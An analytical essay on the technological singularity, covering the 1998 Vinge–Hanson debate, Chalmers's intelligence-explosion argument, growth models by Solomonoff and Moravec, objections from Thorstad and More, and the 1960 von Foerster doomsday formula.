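In the open debate, Finney (1998) examined the common saying that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so the fair question is whether their built-in model of the world works as well on humans as on everything else. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches live off us successfully without predicting most of what we do. We might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans, at a level of detail we can handle.

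Finney's examples show that a very crude model can be good enough for survival, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast something new. Insects' reactions to humans were shaped over many generations by natural selection, which killed off the insects that reacted badly, and not by predicting how humans would behave. The species we see today are the ones that coped. Even now, a butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals doesn't help it when a farmer ploughs up its meadow.

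### Vinge's retreat

Vinge noticed that the usual criticism had changed. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but Hanson's commentators mostly disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He was prepared to defend a mild version of the claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he called this version "still very credible". His intuition still favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible.

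In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. Most of what goes on in a human brain is already unconscious, and the same would be true of the new creature, but its unconscious "intuition" would be far better and draw on huge amounts of information. Vinge found such a creature "fairly imaginable". A novelist could even write its conscious thoughts, which gets around part of Campbell's objection. But its decisions would be no easier to predict, because they would come from the unconscious part, which nobody could follow.

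On 7 September, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He now thought the real disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that a similar change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

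Nine days later Hanson gave up on getting a more specific claim. He wrote "Uncle" on the list and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). The complaint was a little unfair, because people could and did disagree with even that mild claim. Sullivan argued there that companies can already make things that no one person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. He thought that joining minds directly would be revolutionary for individuals but would not change much above that level. If he was right, progress driven by superhuman minds would be much like the progress we already have, and Vinge's mild claim would be false.

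Not everyone adopted Vinge's more careful wording. A later profile in Reason magazine still introduced him as someone who writes about a future that "may be impossible for us even to imagine".

### Horizon or singularity

A limit on prediction also depends on who is predicting. Bostrom made this point in *Re: Black Goo* (1997), posted to the Extropians list a year before the symposium. He was replying to Dan Clemmensen, who defined the singularity as the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom argued that this definition makes the singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even amid hugely accelerated change and exploding computer power. He wanted to keep "singularity" for those events, whether or not anyone could foresee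 the result, and to call the limit on prediction "the horizon". He hoped the new name would also make people less likely to use the idea as an excuse to stop thinking.

Michael Lorrey extended the point during the 1998 debate, arguing that people can see further ahead as they become more intelligent, so the limit moves away as they approach it. He concluded that nobody will ever reach the singularity.

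Vinge replied on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became more than human would "more properly" see a horizon, but he preferred "singularity" for two reasons. First, "horizon" sounded too much like past technological horizons, which flexible human minds had managed to cope with, whereas he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same travellers go on to new country, and he was not sure they would be the same. An embryo grows into a child, but it would be odd to say it has merely moved its horizon. If human-level minds could merge and split like processes in a computer network, it might make no sense to say that "we" had moved on to better things.

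Vinge's two reasons for keeping the word, a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human and the loss of a continuous self, are about the size of the change rather than prediction. Both would be just as large if someone had forecast them correctly. Vinge's use of the word is therefore close to the one Bostrom had wanted, but his reply doesn't answer Bostrom's objection. A limit on foresight depends on who is forecasting, and "horizon" is the more accurate name for it.

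### How much of the claim survives

Nielsen's physical limits are enough to refute the claim that the future after superhuman intelligence is unknowable. Vinge agreed that some of Nielsen's examples were clear goals that even superhuman minds could not reach, and in the end he had only intuition to support the claim. The weaker claim that the future will be less predictable is easy to defend, since even Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might make prediction somewhat harder.

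"Unpredictable in detail" is the strongest grade that holds up, provided that the minds in question are strongly superhuman and not just fast. The chess argument supports it, and nothing in the 1998 exchange refutes it. Hanson and Sullivan showed that people might come to understand such minds, and Bostrom and Finney showed that people might predict some of their behaviour, but none of them offered a way to foresee a particular plan or invention that only a smarter mind could devise. How much else people could foresee depends mostly on whether they knew the new minds' goals. If they did, they could forecast a good deal about the outcome, as a weak chess player can, but otherwise they could say little beyond what physics rules out.

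## The intelligence-explosion claim

The intelligence-explosion claim is about how the superhuman minds assumed by the event-horizon claim would come to exist, and why a mind slightly better than a human one might soon lead to one far better. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's 1965 argument as a list of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject.

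### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
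3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on the research or a general reluctance to do it would count. Lacking the ability would not, because otherwise Chalmers would be claiming little more than that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is slower than most people imagine when they hear "explosion".

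Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that behaves superintelligently would transform the world either way.

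The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at conception doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating brains has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If brain simulation came first, Chalmers expects that simulated researchers on fast hardware would help find an extendible method.

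The third premise is Good's loop. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than its creators. They built something more intelligent than themselves, and AI₁ is a better designer than they were, so it should be able to build a still more intelligent AI₂, and so on. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, and a hundredfold gain counts as superintelligence, then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. The thesis only has to hold for those 49 generations, in some kind of machine that people can build.

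The loop achieves very little if it fails early. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains never stop, but together they make the machines only about 21 per cent more intelligent than they were at the start.

Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" is a single thing. This version requires only an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities, such as doing science, would then grow too if they correlate with programming skill. He thinks this correlation is more plausible for science than for happiness.

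Chalmers expected that if anything stopped the process, it would probably be the motives of people or machines. People might choose not to build AI more intelligent than themselves, or the machines might decide that creating successors was against their interests. After 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers (2012) still held that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless specific conditions prevented it.

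### When a feedback loop runs away

Feedback leads to an explosion only above a certain threshold. Yudkowsky took the threshold in his strong claim from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows only if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split.

Let k be the average number of further improvements that each one triggers, so that the threshold is k = 1. One initial improvement leads to k more, which lead to k² more, so the total is

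1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1.

With k = 0.9, the total is ten improvements. An engineer who makes one improvement gets nine more, which is very useful, but then the process dies out. With k = 0.99, the total is a hundred. At k = 1, the sum has no limit, although each round still brings only one improvement. With k = 1.1, the rounds grow, and the fiftieth contains about 117 improvements. A small difference in k therefore matters far more near 1 than elsewhere.

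The threshold does not determine how fast improvements accumulate. At k = 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds, which takes about a week if a round lasts a day but more than seventy years if a round lasts ten years. The value of k is also unlikely to stay constant. If it starts at 1.5 and falls by 5 per cent each round, the first few rounds would look like the start of an explosion, but the number of improvements per round would start to shrink after eight rounds, and the process would end after about 66 improvements in total.

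### Faster minds and more minds

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster without thinking any better. Suppose that human-level machines take 24 months to design a processor twice as fast as their own. Running on the new processor, they need only 12 months for the next doubling, then 6, then 3. The times add up to

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months,

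so the machines would finish infinitely many design cycles in four years. After twenty cycles they would be thinking about a million times faster than at the start, with two minutes of the four years left. Physics rules out the infinite part, as Chalmers accepts.

None of these machines needs to have an idea that its slower predecessor could not have had. They are examples of Vinge's weak superhumanity, and his question about the very fast dog applies to them. Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but would work well together. If each cycle also made the machines 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

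He credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. But the equations in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, describe something slightly different, a growing number of researchers. Solomonoff let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting machines as the equivalent of so many people, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when machines of roughly human ability join the work. R is the rate of spending on these machines. Then

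c′ = R·x

(ln x)′ = A·c

In the first equation, money buys new machine researchers at the current price. In the second, a bigger community makes the price fall faster. Solomonoff chose A so that a community stuck at its original size would double computing power per dollar every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives R·x = R + A(c² − 1)/2, and so

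c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because the growth rate of c depends on c², c reaches infinity in a finite time T. This time is the integral of 1/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 to infinity, which is about 4.52 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, and Sandberg repeated those figures. Each is about a tenth of a year too long, which doesn't affect the argument.

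R = 1 means that one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Cutting R a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because prices keep falling in the meantime. Solomonoff's scenario used R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. With a budget of $10 million a year, infinity would then come 11 years later, around 2036.

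Most of the growth comes at the very end. With R = 0.1, the community is ten times its original size after about 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

Sandberg points out that the model describes one technical community, not technology in general. It also has no variable for how intelligent each machine is, so a community of a million human-level researchers satisfies the equations as well as a community with one superintelligence. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought that a single machine with n times the capacity should do more than n times as much science, because its parts can share everything, whereas human scientists have to talk to each other. This is plausible, but the equations don't include it.

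### Whether improvements get harder too quickly

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Hanson described the picture he thought many people had in mind. A lone engineer repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task never gets harder and the engineer works faster as it gets smarter, each round is about 1 per cent shorter than the last. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take 101 months in total.

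Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design problems had become harder too. In a 2008 blog post, *Fund UberTool?*, he also wrote that when tools help improve one another, the bursts of progress usually run out quickly.

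The philosopher David Thorstad gives more evidence for this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing spending and staff, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

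Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He replied that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, whose design ability he thought was only somewhat above average, but who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing important.

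Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, so the example is about design ability rather than intelligence. It also isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, as the next step of the loop requires. Thorstad is right, and the Turing example does very little to show that gains would hold up for 49 generations.

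In 2013, Yudkowsky identified the central question as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking you can do after using thought to develop better algorithms, faster computers or larger brains. One of his main sources of evidence was human evolution. Natural selection got from ape-like brains to human ones in a few million years, and he saw no sign that each further gain had needed rapidly increasing effort. This is some evidence that minds somewhat better than an ape's are not extremely hard to find. But it doesn't test whether smarter minds speed up further improvement, because the apes' growing intelligence did not make natural selection any better at designing brains.

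Yudkowsky wanted people to argue about the shape of such returns, because falling productivity does not settle the matter by itself. Solomonoff's model shows why. Change the second equation to

(ln x)′ = A·c·x^(−β)

where β measures how quickly the work gets harder. If β = 0 it never does, and the model is the original one. If β = 1, every doubling of computing power per dollar doubles the research needed for the next doubling. Working through the equations as before, c still reaches infinity in finite time whenever β is below 1. At exactly 1 it grows exponentially, and above 1 it grows more slowly than that.

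Thorstad's own figure for semiconductors implies that β was about 0.2, far below the threshold. From 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21.5 doublings. The research needed per doubling increased eighteen-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings of difficulty. Chips therefore improved much faster than the research got harder, and that increase in difficulty would delay the explosion in Solomonoff's model without preventing it.

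Thorstad has other reasons for doubt that this calculation does not account for. The past rate of decline may not continue, since transistors are now only about ten times the width of an atom. The extra research effort also included a great deal of capital, such as factories, which a more intelligent program would not supply by itself. He adds that one part of a process can hold up all the rest. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not improve, the whole computation runs only ten times faster.

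His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He notes that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of expected scores by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers had already admitted that his own argument fails on some measures of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one. Neither of them has a scale that the other has to accept. It seems better to ask how long the machines take to produce the next improvement, which can be measured in months without agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

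### Slow experiments and slow partners

Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he saw no reason why superintelligence should follow almost automatically. He thought most people doubted the first step when they should have doubted the second. In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, he pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists in humans and that cognitive scientists had not yet used it to produce anything smarter. A human-level mind running very fast would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results.

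Suppose that, in the speed explosion, making each new processor takes one month, however fast its designers think. Design time still shrinks from 24 months towards zero, but each cycle now lasts at least a month. Twenty cycles take 68 months instead of 48, and infinitely many cycles can no longer be completed in a finite time. Growth is still exponential and very rapid, with the machines eventually doubling their speed about every month. The objection therefore has force against a literal runaway but much less against a very fast transition. For it to be stronger, the delays would have to be long or get longer as the machines improved.

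More also argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slow. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a later exchange, treats the surge as one of several versions of the singularity, separate from one where superintelligence immediately follows human-level AI and leaves people behind.

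This second point is mainly about what happens outside the laboratory. More allowed that superintelligence might appear suddenly and still change the world gradually. That would be an intelligence explosion, though a less dramatic one than Vinge described. More is also closer to Chalmers than he first appears. He suggested that large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades, so they disagree only if the gains take centuries. More's objection applies better to Vinge, who wrote of a month or two.

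### Software, chips and factories

How long a machine would have to wait depends on what it is trying to improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, along with the mines and factories that chip production requires. They expect machines to take over factories last and software first, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data.

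Each explosion in their scheme adds a feedback loop to those in the previous explosion. They measure progress in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹³-fold |
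| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to bring new designs into factories | About 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | A further 10⁵-fold, and another 10⁹-fold using the sun's energy from space |

The chances apply once AI has fully automated the work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They are judgements about whether doubling the research effort would more than double the output. If it would, progress accelerates, because the next doubling then has more than twice as much to draw on. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range spans 1, a chance of about 50 per cent means that nobody knows whether progress would accelerate. For hardware they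 give about five doublings, nearly the same as the figure implied by Thorstad's eighteen-fold decline. The two sides use similar evidence about chips but disagree about whether it is any guide to future progress.

Failing this test limits progress less than falling below Yudkowsky's threshold does. If doubling the effort brings only 0.8 doublings of output, each advance takes longer than the last, but the advances continue as long as there is room for them, whereas with k below 1 the total is fixed from the start. Davidson and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" loosely enough to include an enormous but not runaway change, in which automation makes research much faster once and the pace then stays level.

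The objections also do not all apply to the same loop. More's objection that physical work is slow mostly doesn't apply to software, since a new model takes months and smaller changes take much less time, but software's returns are the least certain. Chips and factories have better returns but take much longer. So even if a software explosion failed, a slower one that needed new hardware could still happen, and Davidson and colleagues think people have given that possibility too little attention.

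Even a successful software explosion might stop short of Chalmers's AI++. On the recent trend, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one advance as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models, so the 10¹³-fold growth in the table would produce about four. This estimate already accounts for Thorstad's point about slow growth in ability. Nobody has shown how many such advances separate the most intelligent human from AI++, a mind as far above that person as the person is above a mouse.

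## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and why exponential growth has none

Solomonoff's model of AI research has a singularity in the mathematical sense because its curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Kurzweil's double exponential has none, since it is finite at every date.

A singularity of a function is a point where the function stops behaving normally. It may have no finite value there, or it may lose some other regular property, such as smoothness. The example that matters most for growth is

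f(t) = 1/(T − t)

where t is the time and T is a fixed date. With T = 50, the function equals 0.02 in year 0, 0.1 in year 40, 1 in year 49, and 100 about four days before year 50. At year 50 the formula becomes one divided by zero, which has no value. The function doubles every time the remaining time halves, so it doubles infinitely often before year 50. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 50 is its finite-time singularity.

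An exponential never does this. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year, e^(0.02t), doubles every 34.7 years, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. On any date you care to name, it has an ordinary finite value. (Mathematicians do speak of the exponential function having a singularity "at infinity", but infinity isn't a date.)

An exponential also has no special point where the growth takes a new form. Moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same constant, e^(0.02s), so if you rescale the vertical axis to match, you get the same picture. This is why Modis could move Kurzweil's "knee" by redrawing the graph. If you draw the 2 per cent curve so that its last year just touches the top of the page, the curve passes 5 per cent of the page's height 150 years earlier, whatever the last year is, and seems to turn upwards roughly there. The turn appears around year 350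 if the graph ends in year 500, but around year 850 if it ends in year 1000, and year 350 is then in the flat part.

People often derive the singularity from exponential growth anyway. Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an attack on the whole idea, tells readers to work exponential technological growth through to its logical conclusion, "and there you have the singularity". The 2014 version of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* was more careful, reporting that people commonly cite exponential growth in computing as a reason to expect a singularity soon. That argument can be reasonable if, like Kurzweil, you name a threshold for the curve to pass, but the curve itself doesn't determine the threshold.

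### The exponent that decides it

A single equation covers both kinds of growth:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X might be the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. The percentage growth rate, X′/X, is gX^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, that rate falls as X grows. If φ is 1, it stays at g, and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with X.

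Starting from X = 1 at time zero, the solution for any φ other than 1 is

X = [1 − (φ − 1)gt]^(−1/(φ − 1)).

When φ is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((φ − 1)g), and X becomes infinite. With g = 0.02 the results are:

| φ | X after 50 years | After 100 years | After 400 years | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 25 | never |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 2,981 | never |
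| 1.1 | 2.87 | 9.31 | 9.8 million | 500 |
| 2 | infinite | no value | no value | 50 |

With φ = 1.1, the first doubling takes about 33.5 years, and each later one takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. Those times add up to exactly 500 years. Any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, but the date can be very distant if the exponent is only slightly above 1.

As with Kurzweil's curves, the difference is barely visible in the early years. After 50 years, the curve for φ = 1.1 is less than 6 per cent above the plain exponential.

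### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's objection

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to turn Vinge's runaway into equations of this kind in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his first attempt, W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed and memory of its computers. He assumed that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, so V = e^W. If a fixed number of people work unassisted at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law.

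He then supposed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, so that W′ = V. Because V = e^W, V′ = V·W′ = V². That is the equation above with φ = 2, and its solution is V = 1/(T − t), the function with the singularity at T.

A further version, which Sandberg describes, adds the computers' work to the people's, giving W′ = 1 + V and therefore V′ = V + V². While V is small, the V² term has little effect and Moore's law continues. Once V reaches 1, the computers contribute as much as the people do, and V becomes infinite after one more doubling time at the old Moore's-law pace. If computing power had been doubling every two years, that would take two years.

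That result is very sensitive to the assumption that V = e^W, which Moravec later considered far too optimistic. Finney, who had presented a similar calculation, also doubted in 1999 that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Both would lower φ, but they would remove the singularity only if φ fell to 1 or below.

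Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put this more neatly by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which gives the solution (n/(n − t))^n. This solution becomes infinite at t = n. The exponent is 2 when n = 1 and 1.1 when n = 10. As n grows, the singularity moves further into the future and the curve gets closer to an exponential. Moravec recalled being surprised that merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity.

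Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge and gave two reasons for rejecting exponents above 1. One was that he found it hard to give a theoretical reason why knowledge should grow in proportion to more than its own size. His network analogy, which led him to a double exponential, values a network of n users at n·log(n). Under Metcalfe's law, which puts the value at n², φ would be 2 and knowledge would become infinite in year 50 of the example. So whether Kurzweil's argument leads to a singularity depends on a disputed rule of thumb about the value of networks.

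His other reason, which many people find convincing, was that infinite information is implausible. But an equation can fit the facts for a long time even if it eventually predicts something impossible.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In the best-known example, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, *Science*, 1960) forecast that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

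Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food and mates. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this need not hold for creatures that can communicate. Such creatures can form coalitions, until the whole population is effectively a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then do better at overcoming hazards and grow faster. They therefore made the growth rate rise with the number of people, found 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, and fitted the curve

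N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the φ equation again, with φ very close to 2. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent on average. The three also calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The choice of November 13 was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so 2026.87 only narrows the date to a few days in mid-November, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

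Working the formula through for the middle of each year, and comparing it with rounded United Nations estimates, gives:

| Date | Population on the formula | Actual population | Annual growth on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% |
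| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 15.5% |
| 13 October 2026 | about 2 trillion | 8.3 billion | over 1,000% |

The last of the actual figures comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). For more than thirty years, the formula's main error was to underestimate population. A list of responses kept by Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University includes an item in *Science* from 1975 titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, still put population above the formula's curve in 1994.

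Sandberg, however, says that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970. The dates differ because the growth rate fell below the formula's before total population did. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and by the 1990s it was about 1.5 per cent, half what the formula required. But population had earlier risen so far above the curve that it stayed above it until around 1993.

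### Why growth slowed

In a 1993 paper that Sandberg summarises, the economist Michael Kremer offered a simple explanation of why population might have grown hyperbolically. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. If income per person stays at subsistence level, every improvement goes into supporting a larger population. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so φ equals 2.

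That loop depends on people having more children as they get richer, and they stopped doing so. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, describes this change as a shift from having many children to having fewer and investing more in each. Technology kept improving, but the improvements no longer led to more people.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is right about the equation but unfair to the paper, whose last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady. According to the paper, this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

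Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. Time (1960) reported this, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and meant to show that something would have to limit the growth. Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards and found that the first human, a hypothetical Adam, would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, so they almost certainly knew that the formula failed outside a certain range.

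Even within that range, the fit was less impressive than it looked. In the interactive model in *End of the world in 2026?*, moving doomsday to about 2100 and changing the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 still gives a reasonably good match. Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data going back to 10,000 BCE and found that population grew exponentially at first, then gradually faster than that, and sped up again around 1700. If he is right, a single hyperbola doesn't describe the whole record well.

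The day passed quietly. Researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reported that superintelligent computers were on the agenda. Some of the coverage confused the two kinds of growth. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) describes a population that would "increase exponentially to infinity", but exponential growth gives a finite population at every date. At the 1.5 per cent growth the formula gives for 1960, an exponential would have reached only about 7.6 billion by November 2026, slightly below the real figure.

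### Singularities as signs of a change

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted a more elaborate curve of this type to world population, economic output and financial data in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001). Their curve speeds up towards a final date T while swinging above and below its trend, with the swings coming faster as T approaches. They took the idea from physics, where some materials show similar oscillations before they break.

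They did not expect anything to become infinite. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they call singularities mathematical idealisations that do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Water coming to the boil is an everyday example. They concluded that the present era would end irreversibly and that innovation of the familiar kind could not prevent this, because it was part of what drove the curve upwards.

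Population gives this reading some support, since its hyperbolic growth did end and something different replaced it. But the change was a slowdown that began some sixty years before the date when the curve reaches infinity, and neither the slowdown nor its timing could be predicted from the curve. Models of cities show the same uncertainty about what comes next. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) found that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, which leads to a finite-time singularity if resources hold out. They expected resources to run short first and the city to collapse, unless an innovation started a new round of growth. Each new round would have to come sooner than the last, so innovation would only postpone the collapse.

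A singularity in a well-fitted equation is therefore good evidence that the growth will change by a certain date, but poor evidence of when the change will start or what will follow.

### The centre of a black hole and its horizon

Physicists also use the word for a place where a theory stops working. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the singularity is at the centre of a black hole. The equations give infinite density and infinite curvature of space and time there, so they no longer provide a usable description. The event horizon is a boundary further out, and not even light can escape from inside it.

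General relativity still holds at the event horizon. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon, and the theory predicts what would happen next. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, ignoring its rotation, the fall from the horizon to the singularity would take at most about a minute, and known physics describes almost all of the fall.

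Writers on the technological singularity often confuse a singularity with an event horizon. *FAI FAQ draft*, a post written for a guide to AI safety, said that Vinge's 1993 essay called the arrival of superintelligence an "event horizon", and linked this to the breakdown of physics. One reader objected that physics works at the horizon and fails only at or near the singularity. Another pointed out that the 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, and wondered whether the comparison came from something else Vinge had written.

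In a 1983 article in *Omni*, Vernor Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole rather than its horizon. The centre was the better comparison for his point that our models would fail.

"Event horizon" is a misleading name for a limit on prediction, because outsiders cannot see past a real event horizon but can predict much of what happens behind it. When Bostrom proposed the word "horizon" in 1997, he meant one that depends on the observer, like the horizon at sea, whereas a black hole's event horizon is in the same place for everyone.

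In 1998 Vinge took the word from physics and said that nothing has to become infinite. At a conference in 2005, he also drew on mathematics, where a singularity can simply be a place where some regularity property is lost.

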